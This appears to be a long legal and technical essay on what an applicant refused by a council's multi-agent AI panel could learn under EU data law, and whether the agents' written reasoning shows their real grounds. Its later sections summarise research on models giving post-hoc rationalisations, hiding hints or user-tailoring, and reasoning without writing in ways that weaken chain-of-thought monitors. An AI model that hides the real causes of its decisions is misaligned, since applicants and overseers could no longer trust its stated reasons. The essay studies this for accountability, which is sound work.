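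The CJEU cited *YS* as a contrast and did not overrule it. The difference seems to be that an examiner assesses a person, whereas a legal analysis works out what the law requires. An assessor agent does both. "She chose to leave her job" is a judgement about Ms A and resembles the examiner's comment. "The scheme counts wages in the month they arrive" interprets a rule, so under *YS* it isn't her data. "Her household is therefore over the limit" applies the rule to her, and a court could decide either way. Under *YS* it would be information about how the council applied its scheme, but under a later judgment an assessment of someone's ability to pay is personal data.

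That later judgment, the CJEU's *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), also decided what a "copy" is. A man had asked CRIF, a company that supplies creditworthiness information, for the emails and database extracts containing his data, and CRIF sent him a summary list. The court held that a person must receive a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all their data, not just a general description. An organisation must supply extracts or even whole documents only if the person needs them to exercise their rights under the GDPR.

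The CJEU thought this particularly likely where an organisation has generated data about a person from other data, since such data may be hard to understand without its context. The assessors' findings fit that description well. Ms A would learn very little from an entry such as "hardship: avoidable" without the sentences that led up to it. Her best argument for seeing the transcript is therefore that the findings are her data and that she can't understand them without the surrounding messages.

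*YS* still limits what she could get this way. The council could send her the remarks about her own conduct but black out the passage she most needs, the assessors' discussion of what the scheme means by income.

Under *Nowak*, Ms A could also use the right to correct inaccurate data. The CJEU said that an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner actually thought. If the chair's summary stated that the panel had found both conditions unmet, it would misreport the assessors in the same way, and the council would have to correct it. The correction would not reverse the refusal, but it would give her something to show a reviewer. She could not use the right to change an assessor's opinion that she should have kept her job, just as Nowak could not use it to correct his wrong answers.

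The action log raises fewer difficulties. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that a customer was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done so. Ms A could rely on that ruling to learn when the system had opened her bank statements. This information might also show her whether the panel had considered her application more than once.

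### The AI Act and its delayed start

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not wholly automated. They are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, which in Ms A's case is the council, must provide these explanations. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

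The annex includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential public assistance, which probably covers a hardship grant. It also includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. A claim under Article 86 would not fail just because an officer signed the decision, so the article would help most where the GDPR right might fail. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

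What Article 86 would give Ms A is less certain. The council might tell her that the panel recommended a refusal, that an officer accepted the recommendation, and that the main elements were the scheme's two conditions. A court could decide that "meaningful" requires more, perhaps by drawing on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but the CJEU has not yet settled this.

The date on which Article 86 takes effect is also hard to establish. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which will apply to the systems listed in Annex III from 2 December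 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns organisations not to treat the postponement as a blanket extension.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it seems to have kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Formally, Ms A can already use it. But Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in the first of the postponed sections. Until it applies, the council can argue that no system is legally "high-risk" yet and that Article 86 therefore covers none. She could answer that the annex already lists systems like the panel. The council's reading seems better, which would leave Article 86 with little or no practical effect until 2 December 2027.

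Even if she won that argument, the council might have little to tell her, because the duties that would produce the information are in the postponed sections. Providers do not yet have to build in automatic logging, and deployers do not yet have to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, says that the council would base its explanation on the provider's instructions for use, which providers also do not yet have to supply.

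Systems already in use may have even longer to comply. The original Act exempted most of them unless their design changed significantly, but required those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. A council that bought its panel early could therefore have until then.

### A stronger right for borrowers

If Ms A applied to a bank for a loan to cover her rent arrears, Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive would help her more than Article 86. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026. If the bank uses automated processing of personal data to assess her creditworthiness, she can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the decision.

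The directive uses the word "involves" where the GDPR uses "solely", so the bank can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal. It also connects the explanation to a person who can change the result. A borrower who learned that the bank had counted back pay as regular income could point this out and ask for a new assessment. Directives take effect through national legislation, so the details may differ between countries. This one doesn't cover Ms A's grant application, so she has a clearer right to challenge an automated refusal of a loan than of emergency help.

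American law has for decades required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but the reasons can be brief. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. Such a notice might give Ms A two reasons, "income" and "reason for leaving employment". Both would be accurate and she could respond to them, but she would not learn that neither had persuaded a majority.

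### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon amend the articles Ms A would rely on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a "digital omnibus" separate from the one on the AI Act. The main change to access requests would let an organisation refuse or charge for a request if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

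At present, a person's motive for requesting their data hardly matters. In a 2023 case about medical records, the CJEU held that a patient could demand a free first copy even if he wanted it for a claim against his dentist. Ms A wants her record to contest a refusal, and under the Commission's wording the council might call that an abuse. She would have a good counterargument, since Article 15 exists partly to let people check that an organisation has used their data lawfully. But she would have to win the dispute before she saw anything, and some applicants would give up.

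The Commission would also rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which an organisation may take automated decisions. The exceptions would stay broadly the same, and after *SCHUFA* the new form would change less than it seems to. The larger change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders and other businesses to automate refusals, but the council would still need a law to authorise its panel. Article 15 would keep the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", so the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should still apply.

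The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position on the proposals (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The final wording depends on an agreement with the European Parliament and may differ from the Commission's version.

### What Ms A could obtain

If the refusal was fully automated, the GDPR would give Ms A more of the record than the duty to give reasons would, though she would get it in separate parts.

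| Part of the record | Her best claim under the GDPR | What she would probably receive |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Copy of her data; *Pankki S* | The data that the system used and when it consulted them; perhaps not the software version |
| Transcript | Copy of the findings about her, with enough context to understand them | Extracts, possibly without the discussion of what the scheme's rules mean |
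| Private reasoning | Copy of her data, in principle | Nothing, unless a data protection authority obtained the text and ordered its release |
| Votes | Explanation of the procedure actually applied | How the chair counted the votes, and perhaps each assessor's findings |
| Chair's summary | Copy of her data, and correction if it misreports the findings | Most of the paragraph |
| Statement of reasons | Explanation of the result | A fuller letter that mentions the back pay and her reason for leaving work |

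The votes would be the most valuable item, and she has a fairly strong claim to an account of how the chair counted them, because it would be hard to describe the procedure that the panel "actually applied" without mentioning that the chair counted votes on the outcome. But she would have to ask about vote counting specifically, and nothing in the refusal letter would lead her to do so. A general request for "the logic involved" might produce only a general answer.

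The council's answer could also come too late for her appeal. It normally has a month to answer a request under Article 15, and it can extend this if the request is complex. If she has only three weeks to ask for a review of the refusal, she may have to write her appeal before she knows the grounds. The council could avoid this by sending the votes and findings with the refusal letter, or by extending the review deadline until after it answers her request.

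## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it answered as it did

A language model can reach a result one way and then write a respectable reason that played no part in it. Ms A might use the GDPR to obtain the passages in which the assessors discuss her. In one of them, the third assessor writes that leaving her job was a choice. She would probably take this as the reason for its vote, and might build her appeal around why she had to leave. If the assessors wrote reasons that played no part in their votes, premise 3, that the record is evidence of the actual grounds, would fail for the part of the record she most wants.

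Researchers distinguish the faithfulness of written reasoning, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a reader. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning faithful only if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, though the reasoning may leave out minor calculations.

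Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, the method taught in school. That method is correct, but the description leaves out part of what the model did.

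The letter to Ms A is also an explanation that a model wrote after the event. The assessors' opinions are more likely to be faithful because the assessors wrote them before voting, so the opinions could at least have influenced the result.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

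Turpin and colleagues (2023) used a subtler hint, reordering the options in their prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when the answer there was wrong, which reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

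More recent results vary widely. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of the questions where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3 per cent. The council can therefore learn little about the model its supplier rents from a rate measured on a different model, and even a rate measured on the supplier's model could be out of date after an update.

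The rate also depends on how the information reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's leanings, as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

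Gema and colleagues found that the models' answers followed the user's preference about half the time, and checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when evidence of the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points in one model to 77 in another. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in only seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points.

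Ms A's assessors work under conditions similar to those in which these models disclosed least. They read her form and bank statements as documents, and anything they concluded from her surname or address would be an inference. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment tested whether models tailor answers to please a user, and the assessors have no reason to please Ms A. But anyone testing whether the panel's reasoning would reveal a bias should hide the cue in a bank statement rather than announce it at the top of the prompt.

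A low rate of acknowledgement shows that a model leaves out factors that affected its answer. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning contributed to the answer. Researchers also have to think of a factor before they can plant it, so this test would not reveal a bias against one postcode unless somebody already suspected it.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

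Other tests measure whether the written steps affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues collected a model's reasoning, cut it off after each sentence, and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after twenty, the last eighteen were probably post hoc.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* to find the sentence at which a model's answer settles. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, measuring each model's confidence in its answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence instead of building gradually. In one model's answers to competition problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 often settled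 on an answer after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 per cent.

They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to see which parts affected its answer. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the decisive sentence, compared with 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. The later text often contained doubts and rechecks that looked like deliberation but had little effect on the answer.

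Scalena and colleagues say the later steps have little to no influence. This is slightly too strong, because the answer changed in 28 per cent of cases when they changed half of the later numbers. The comparison also favoured their conclusion. When they altered the earlier part, they deleted everything after the decisive sentence, which left the model no chance to correct the mistake.

Still, their results should worry anyone reading an assessor's private reasoning. The assessor might write a paragraph weighing Ms A's duty to her father against her need for a wage after it has settled on an answer. Separately, readers may not be able to pick out the sentence that mattered. The experiment also left out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. If a model can judge a grant application at once, even less of what it writes may affect its decision.

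Deleting or altering a step in a model's written reasoning can make the step seem less or more important than it was. A model may keep its answer after losing a step because it has another way to reach that answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12". The step could still have contributed to the original answer. An answer may also change because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, rather than because the missing step was important.

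### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from the numbers inside the model as it writes. At each point in the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when made to answer immediately, and with a second model's report on whether the text so far had reached an answer.

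On general-knowledge questions, which mostly need recall, the probe could often predict the model's final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. The model already had an answer but kept writing as if it were still working one out. On graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader improved. A score of zero means they improved at the same rate, as they should if the text reflects the model's progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller contrast. On the general-knowledge questions, the researchers could cut up to 80 per cent of the text with little loss of accuracy.

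Some of the apparent hesitation was genuine. Sentences in which a model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found a large change in the model's leaning, but the results were inconsistent on whether the change happened at the same sentence. A visible change of mind therefore suggests that the model was undecided at some point, but it may not show when the model settled on an answer.

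Using a probe avoids the confusion that comes from editing text, but showing that someone could extract the answer from the model's activity does not prove that the model was using it. A probe also requires access to the model's internals. Ms A's council rents its model through a supplier from a developer that won't even release the private reasoning, so neither she nor the council could run such a test.

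### Judging one explanation at a time

Most of these experiments measure how often a model's reasoning is faithful across hundreds of questions. Ms A needs to know whether one particular explanation is faithful, which is harder to determine. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested automatic detectors on about 1,300 pieces of reasoning from four models. Human annotators had labelled each piece as faithful or unfaithful.

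They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, at least as high as any of the purpose-built measures, because 69 per cent of the unfaithful explanations came with wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, none of the purpose-built measures did detectably better than chance. A language model that judged the reasoning did better, but its score fell from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

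One measure removes a step from the reasoning and treats the reasoning as more faithful if the answer changes. It scored 0.349, tending to rate rationalisations as more faithful than real reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the step, whereas a rationalisation fails without it.

These results are discouraging for people whom a panel has wrongly refused, because detection was worst on wrong answers. An examiner can look up the right answer to a logic puzzle, but not whether hardship was unavoidable. Caution is warranted, though, because two of the four models are small, none is recent, and the human annotators judged faithfulness without a complete view of what happened inside the models.

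Access to a model's internals helps in judging whether its written reasoning shows why it answered as it did. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks how a model's internal activity changes as it writes. On one of the models tested, the detector averaged about 75 per cent accuracy across five sets of questions, adjusted so that guessing would score 50. A language model that read only the text scored between 44 and 67 per cent. An expert reviewer with access to the model could therefore learn more than Ms A could from the text alone, but would still misjudge about one explanation in four.

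### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. It argues that critics have concluded too much from hint tests. A model's computation is spread across many parts of its network, so a few sentences can't describe all of it. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

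They first repeated the usual test on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80 per cent of the time, which is the usual result. They then replaced the whole text of these supposedly unfaithful explanations with an ellipsis. The answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in up to 72 per cent with larger models. In those cases, the explanation had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

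Next, they had the models answer each question many times. Within 16 attempts, one small model mentioned the professor's opinion at least once on nearly 90 per cent of questions, while the other two small models did so on fewer than 50 per cent. With less conspicuous hints, such as black squares beside the suggested option, extra attempts hardly helped the small models.

Their most interesting experiment separated two routes by which a hint could change an answer. The hint could act directly, or it could change the reasoning, which then changed the answer. To measure the second route, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint but that did not mention it, and placed it under the original question without the hint:

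indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, original reasoning)

This difference would be zero if the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. For the professor's opinion, it was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning its source. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one for some models and smaller for others.

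Suppose Ms A's surname led an assessor to write a harsher account of why she left her job, and that account led it to vote against her. On Zaman and Srivastava's evidence, the account could be a real cause of the vote, so rebutting it might change the result. But she would still not learn that her surname had played a part. Their argument supports contesting the written reasoning much better than it supports treating that reasoning as a complete list of grounds.

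Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the model they used to detect mentions of a hint was unreliable. It found 31 per cent of the mentions that people found, and 36 per cent of the cases it flagged were correct. They reran two of their tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions stayed the same.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous where people rely on the text. In their survey of 1,000 papers on written reasoning, 21.7 per cent built a method or a safety argument that depended on the reasoning being faithful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would keep using written reasoning alongside other checks, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all of it is faithful. They disagree mainly over what to call an omission.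 The name matters less to Ms A, who is worse off whenever the record leaves out a factor that changed her result.

People rationalise too, but Barez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect more of a model. In important matters, others can check what a person says against documents, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings in ways that would be wrong with a person. Ms A's reviewer could at least check the assessors' reasoning against her bank statements and the scheme's rules.

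### When a model needs to write

A stronger defence of written reasoning applies only to difficult tasks. Someone multiplying two large numbers on paper relies on the figures they write down, so those figures are part of the calculation. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues argue that when models are trained to reason at length, their written steps can hold intermediate results that the answer depends on.

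Emmons and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, a model that needs intermediate steps to complete a task has to write them down, so its reasoning is more informative than on a task it could do without them. Barez and colleagues themselves think researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. The difference that Boppana and colleagues found between recall and science questions supports this, as does the finding by Scalena and colleagues that models try out and abandon real alternatives before settling on an answer.

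When written reasoning helps a model solve a hard task, the words themselves may not be what helps. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models, particularly after special training, solved additional problems when researchers gave them meaningless dots to process instead of reasoning. The dots provided more computation but no explanation. If a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, there is therefore good reason to expect that reasoning to be informative, but no guarantee that it is.

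The condition matters because refusing a grant may need no written reasoning. The scheme has two requirements, and the evidence is one form and a few bank statements. Adding up several months of payments may require some working. Deciding whether a woman who left her job to look after her father could have avoided hardship is closer to a single judgement, which a capable model could make before writing anything. These experiments did not test grant decisions, which seem more like the general-knowledge questions than the graduate-level science.

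Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this range by how long a person would typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time when it isn't allowed to write any reasoning. The tasks come from 43 benchmarks.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured something similar for its December 2026 report, introduced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

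Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Developers want better models for many other reasons, so they are likely to increase this ability even if they don't intend to.

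The argument that a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer becomes weaker as models improve. A hardship application still differs from a mathematics problem, and a model that can work without writing may still use what it writes. But if the supplier replaced the assessors' model with a better one, the panel might make fewer mistakes while its written reasoning became a poorer guide to how it reached its decisions.

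### What the assessors' words are evidence of

Premise 3 holds in a weaker form. The assessors' written reasoning is evidence of the grounds for their answers, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether a ground appears in the text and what kind of ground it is.

If an assessor wrote that Ms A's surname made her story less believable, that would be strong evidence of an improper ground. The sentence would show that the assessor had connected her surname with the decision, and anything it wrote before voting could have influenced its vote. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a model can mention a factor that had no effect on its answer. But the council would need a good explanation. The assessor is unlikely to have written the sentence merely to please a reader, because developers try to stop models from writing such things.

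Reasoning that never mentions her surname proves much less. Suppose a panel refuses 1,000 applicants and surnames influence 100 of those refusals. Suppose also that the assessors mention the influence a quarter of the time, which is about how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint, and never mention it when it wasn't there. Then 975 records don't mention the influence, but surnames still affected 75 of those refusals, or 7.7 per cent. An applicant with one of these records learns only that the chance her surname influenced the refusal is 7.7 per cent rather than 10.

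At Qwen3-8B's rate of 89.4 per cent, the risk would fall to about 1.2 per cent, which would be reassuring if the rate also held for prejudice. Both rates were measured using harmless hints in multiple-choice questions, and the rate for prejudice is probably lower because developers train models not to express it. The council should therefore not answer a complaint of discrimination by saying that the record shows no sign of it.

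Most of the reasons in a record will be respectable ones, such as "her income is over the limit". It is harder to tell whether these are the real reasons, because a model that voted for some other reason might write the same thing. Ms A can still learn from the record what the council's system put forward against her, and she can check it against the scheme's rules and her own bank statements whether or not it was the real cause.

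A replay test that changes why she left her job could show whether that fact decided the vote. If the third assessor voted against her because she chose to leave, its vote should usually change when the form is changed to show that her employer closed down. If it still votes to refuse her in most of twenty such runs, her choice to leave was probably not the deciding reason, and she should not use her appeal to contest it.

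## Whether the agents' transcript explains the group's decision

Suppose everything Ms A's three assessors wrote was faithful, so that the second voted to refuse because it counted the back pay as income, and the third because it thought she could have kept her job. She would then know why each assessor voted as it did, but not why the panel refused her, because each of the two assessors that voted against her thought she met the condition the other thought she failed.

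| | Hardship unavoidable (p)? | Income under the limit (q)? | Grant (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent when taken together, even though each assessor's own answers are consistent. This is a problem for premise 3, that the record is evidence of the actual grounds, because even if the record is perfectly accurate, there may be no ground for refusal that most of the panel shared.

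### Majorities for both conditions and against the grant

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this pattern the doctrinal paradox after finding it in courts with several judges. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of three judges deciding a breach of contract claim. The first judge finds that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, the second finds only a contract, and the third finds only a breach. Each point has majority support, but only the first judge would hold the defendant liable.

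List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) describes a more extreme case. Three workers have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, although two of the three accept each condition. If the hardship scheme had a third condition, a panel could refuse Ms A unanimously even though, for each condition, most of its members thought she met it. The council could then truthfully write that all its assessors had voted against her.

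List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No voting rule can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete and consistent if it works for any combination of consistent individual opinions, counts every member equally, and decides each proposition in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that proposition.

Ms A's case shows why. Exactly two assessors accept p, two accept q, and two accept that she does not meet both conditions. Under a rule that treats these three propositions alike, the panel has to accept all of them or reject all of them. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. It also contradicts itself if it rejects them, because it then has to accept that the hardship was avoidable, that her income was over the limit, and that she met both conditions.

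### How the council could handle the split

The usual solution is to treat the conditions and the result differently. The chair could count the votes on each condition and derive the result from them, which would give Ms A the grant. The council could then state grounds that most of the panel accepted, but two of its three assessors would have voted against the decision.

When a grant requires every condition to be met, voting on each condition separately can only help applicants. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that any grant that passes a direct vote also passes a vote on each condition, because everyone who votes for the grant accepts every condition. When a penalty requires every condition to be met, voting on each one separately can only hurt the person facing the penalty. In the contract case, the defendant loses only if the court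 counts votes on each issue.

Suppose, for illustration, that each assessor judges each condition correctly four times in five, and that their mistakes are independent. If they vote on the outcome, they will wrongly refuse about 30 per cent of the applicants who meet both conditions, compared with about 20 per cent if they vote on each condition. Among applicants who meet only one condition, they will wrongly approve about 7 per cent by voting on the outcome and 9 per cent by voting on each condition. Voting on each condition looks better for a scheme meant to prevent evictions.

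On the same assumptions, about one deserving applicant in ten would face a split like Ms A's. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. The council could find out for its own scheme by having the supplier count such splits in the findings it already stores.

Voting on the outcome has some justification when the conditions overlap, since an assessor's overall judgement of a case may then be better than its separate findings. Kornhauser and Sager once admitted, in a line that *A general method* quotes, that "we have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed". In *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993), they suggest that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the result matters more than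 the reasons for it. A metavote would work poorly for a panel of agents, because once everyone knows the findings, choosing the method amounts to choosing the result. The council should therefore fix the rule before any applications arrive.

A group can also make its views consistent by keeping the result and overturning the majority view on one of the conditions. List and Pettit mention this option, and a chair agent would in effect take it if its letter to Ms A cited only her income.

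The council could instead report the split to Ms A and pass the case to an officer. Her application would still be undecided, but the report would show that the assessors disagree about whether overdue wages count as income. The council needs to settle that question for every later applicant too.

The invented figures assumed independent mistakes. Ms A's assessors read one another's opinions before they voted, so that assumption is doubtful.

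### Whether the messages change any votes

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, examined what happens when an agent changes its answer after reading other agents' messages. They tested three fairly small open models on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. In each debate, three copies of one model answered separately, then read one another's replies and answered again, for three rounds. A model may change its answer just because someone asks again, so the researchers also had agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing other agents' replies.

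For each multiple-choice reply in which an agent had changed its answer, they then reran the agent from the point where it had read the round's messages but written nothing, and made it choose immediately. If this forced choice matched the new answer, the agent had probably settled on it before writing its reasons.

| Model | Forced choice matched the new answer, in debate | Forced choice matched the new answer, alone | Accuracy of debate compared with the initial vote | Unanimous wrong answers in debate compared with working alone |
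|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

An assessor that switched to a refusal after reading the others might therefore write a paragraph justifying a choice it had already made. Its reasons would then be largely post hoc, even though they came before its vote in the transcript. But in about a third of the changes by Qwen3.5-9B, the forced choice differed from the final answer, so what the agent wrote may well have mattered in those cases.

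The messages that the agents read had a clearer effect. Batra and colleagues removed either the answer or the reasoning from the other agents' messages and found that the reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the influence on Qwen3.5-9B. If one of Ms A's assessors had changed its vote, she would probably learn more about why from the messages it had just read than from the explanation it wrote next.

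How a prompt describes the other agents also affects their influence. All three models gave more weight to an agent with a good track record than to one introduced as a professor, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. If the supplier's prompt called the second assessor "highly reliable on income questions", that phrase could change votes, but Ms A wouldn't see it in a transcript that contained only the messages.

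In other debates, hardly any agents change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, discuss 50 survey questions with no correct answer, all about political and social issues. For each turn, Qian told the agent to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone.

The tone instruction strongly affected what the agents said about one another's arguments. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3 per cent of hostile ones. But in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons, an agent's last choice was the same as its first. A transcript full of sharp disagreement may therefore reflect one line in a prompt and have little to do with the result.

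Agents sometimes changed their reasons but kept their answers. In a debate about whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls, one agent accepted two criticisms of its argument and rewrote its statement, but gave the same answer. An assessor could likewise withdraw its claim that Ms A chose to leave her job, find another objection and still vote to refuse. Ms A would then have good reason to doubt that either objection decided its vote.

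These results are compatible, because Qian counted how often agents changed their minds, while Batra and colleagues mostly studied cases where agents had done so. Neither study tested decisions that apply a rule to someone's documents. Still, both suggest that Ms A should start with the assessors' first opinions, since in later replies the assessors may be defending those opinions or justifying a switch.

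### How much agreement is worth

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Batra and colleagues measured this with a formula for the number of independent voters that three agents are worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors on the same question. Three agents count as three voters if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and as one voter if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1).

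On questions where the agents initially disagreed, a group that had debated for twelve rounds was equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, which means a correlation of at least 0.9 between agents. When the agents reconsidered alone instead, the group was equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds adopted the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases.

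If Ms A's panel had gone on talking, the first assessor might well have given in. Ms A would then have received a unanimous refusal with no more evidence behind it, and only the panel's first opinions, not the final votes, would have shown the split over the conditions.

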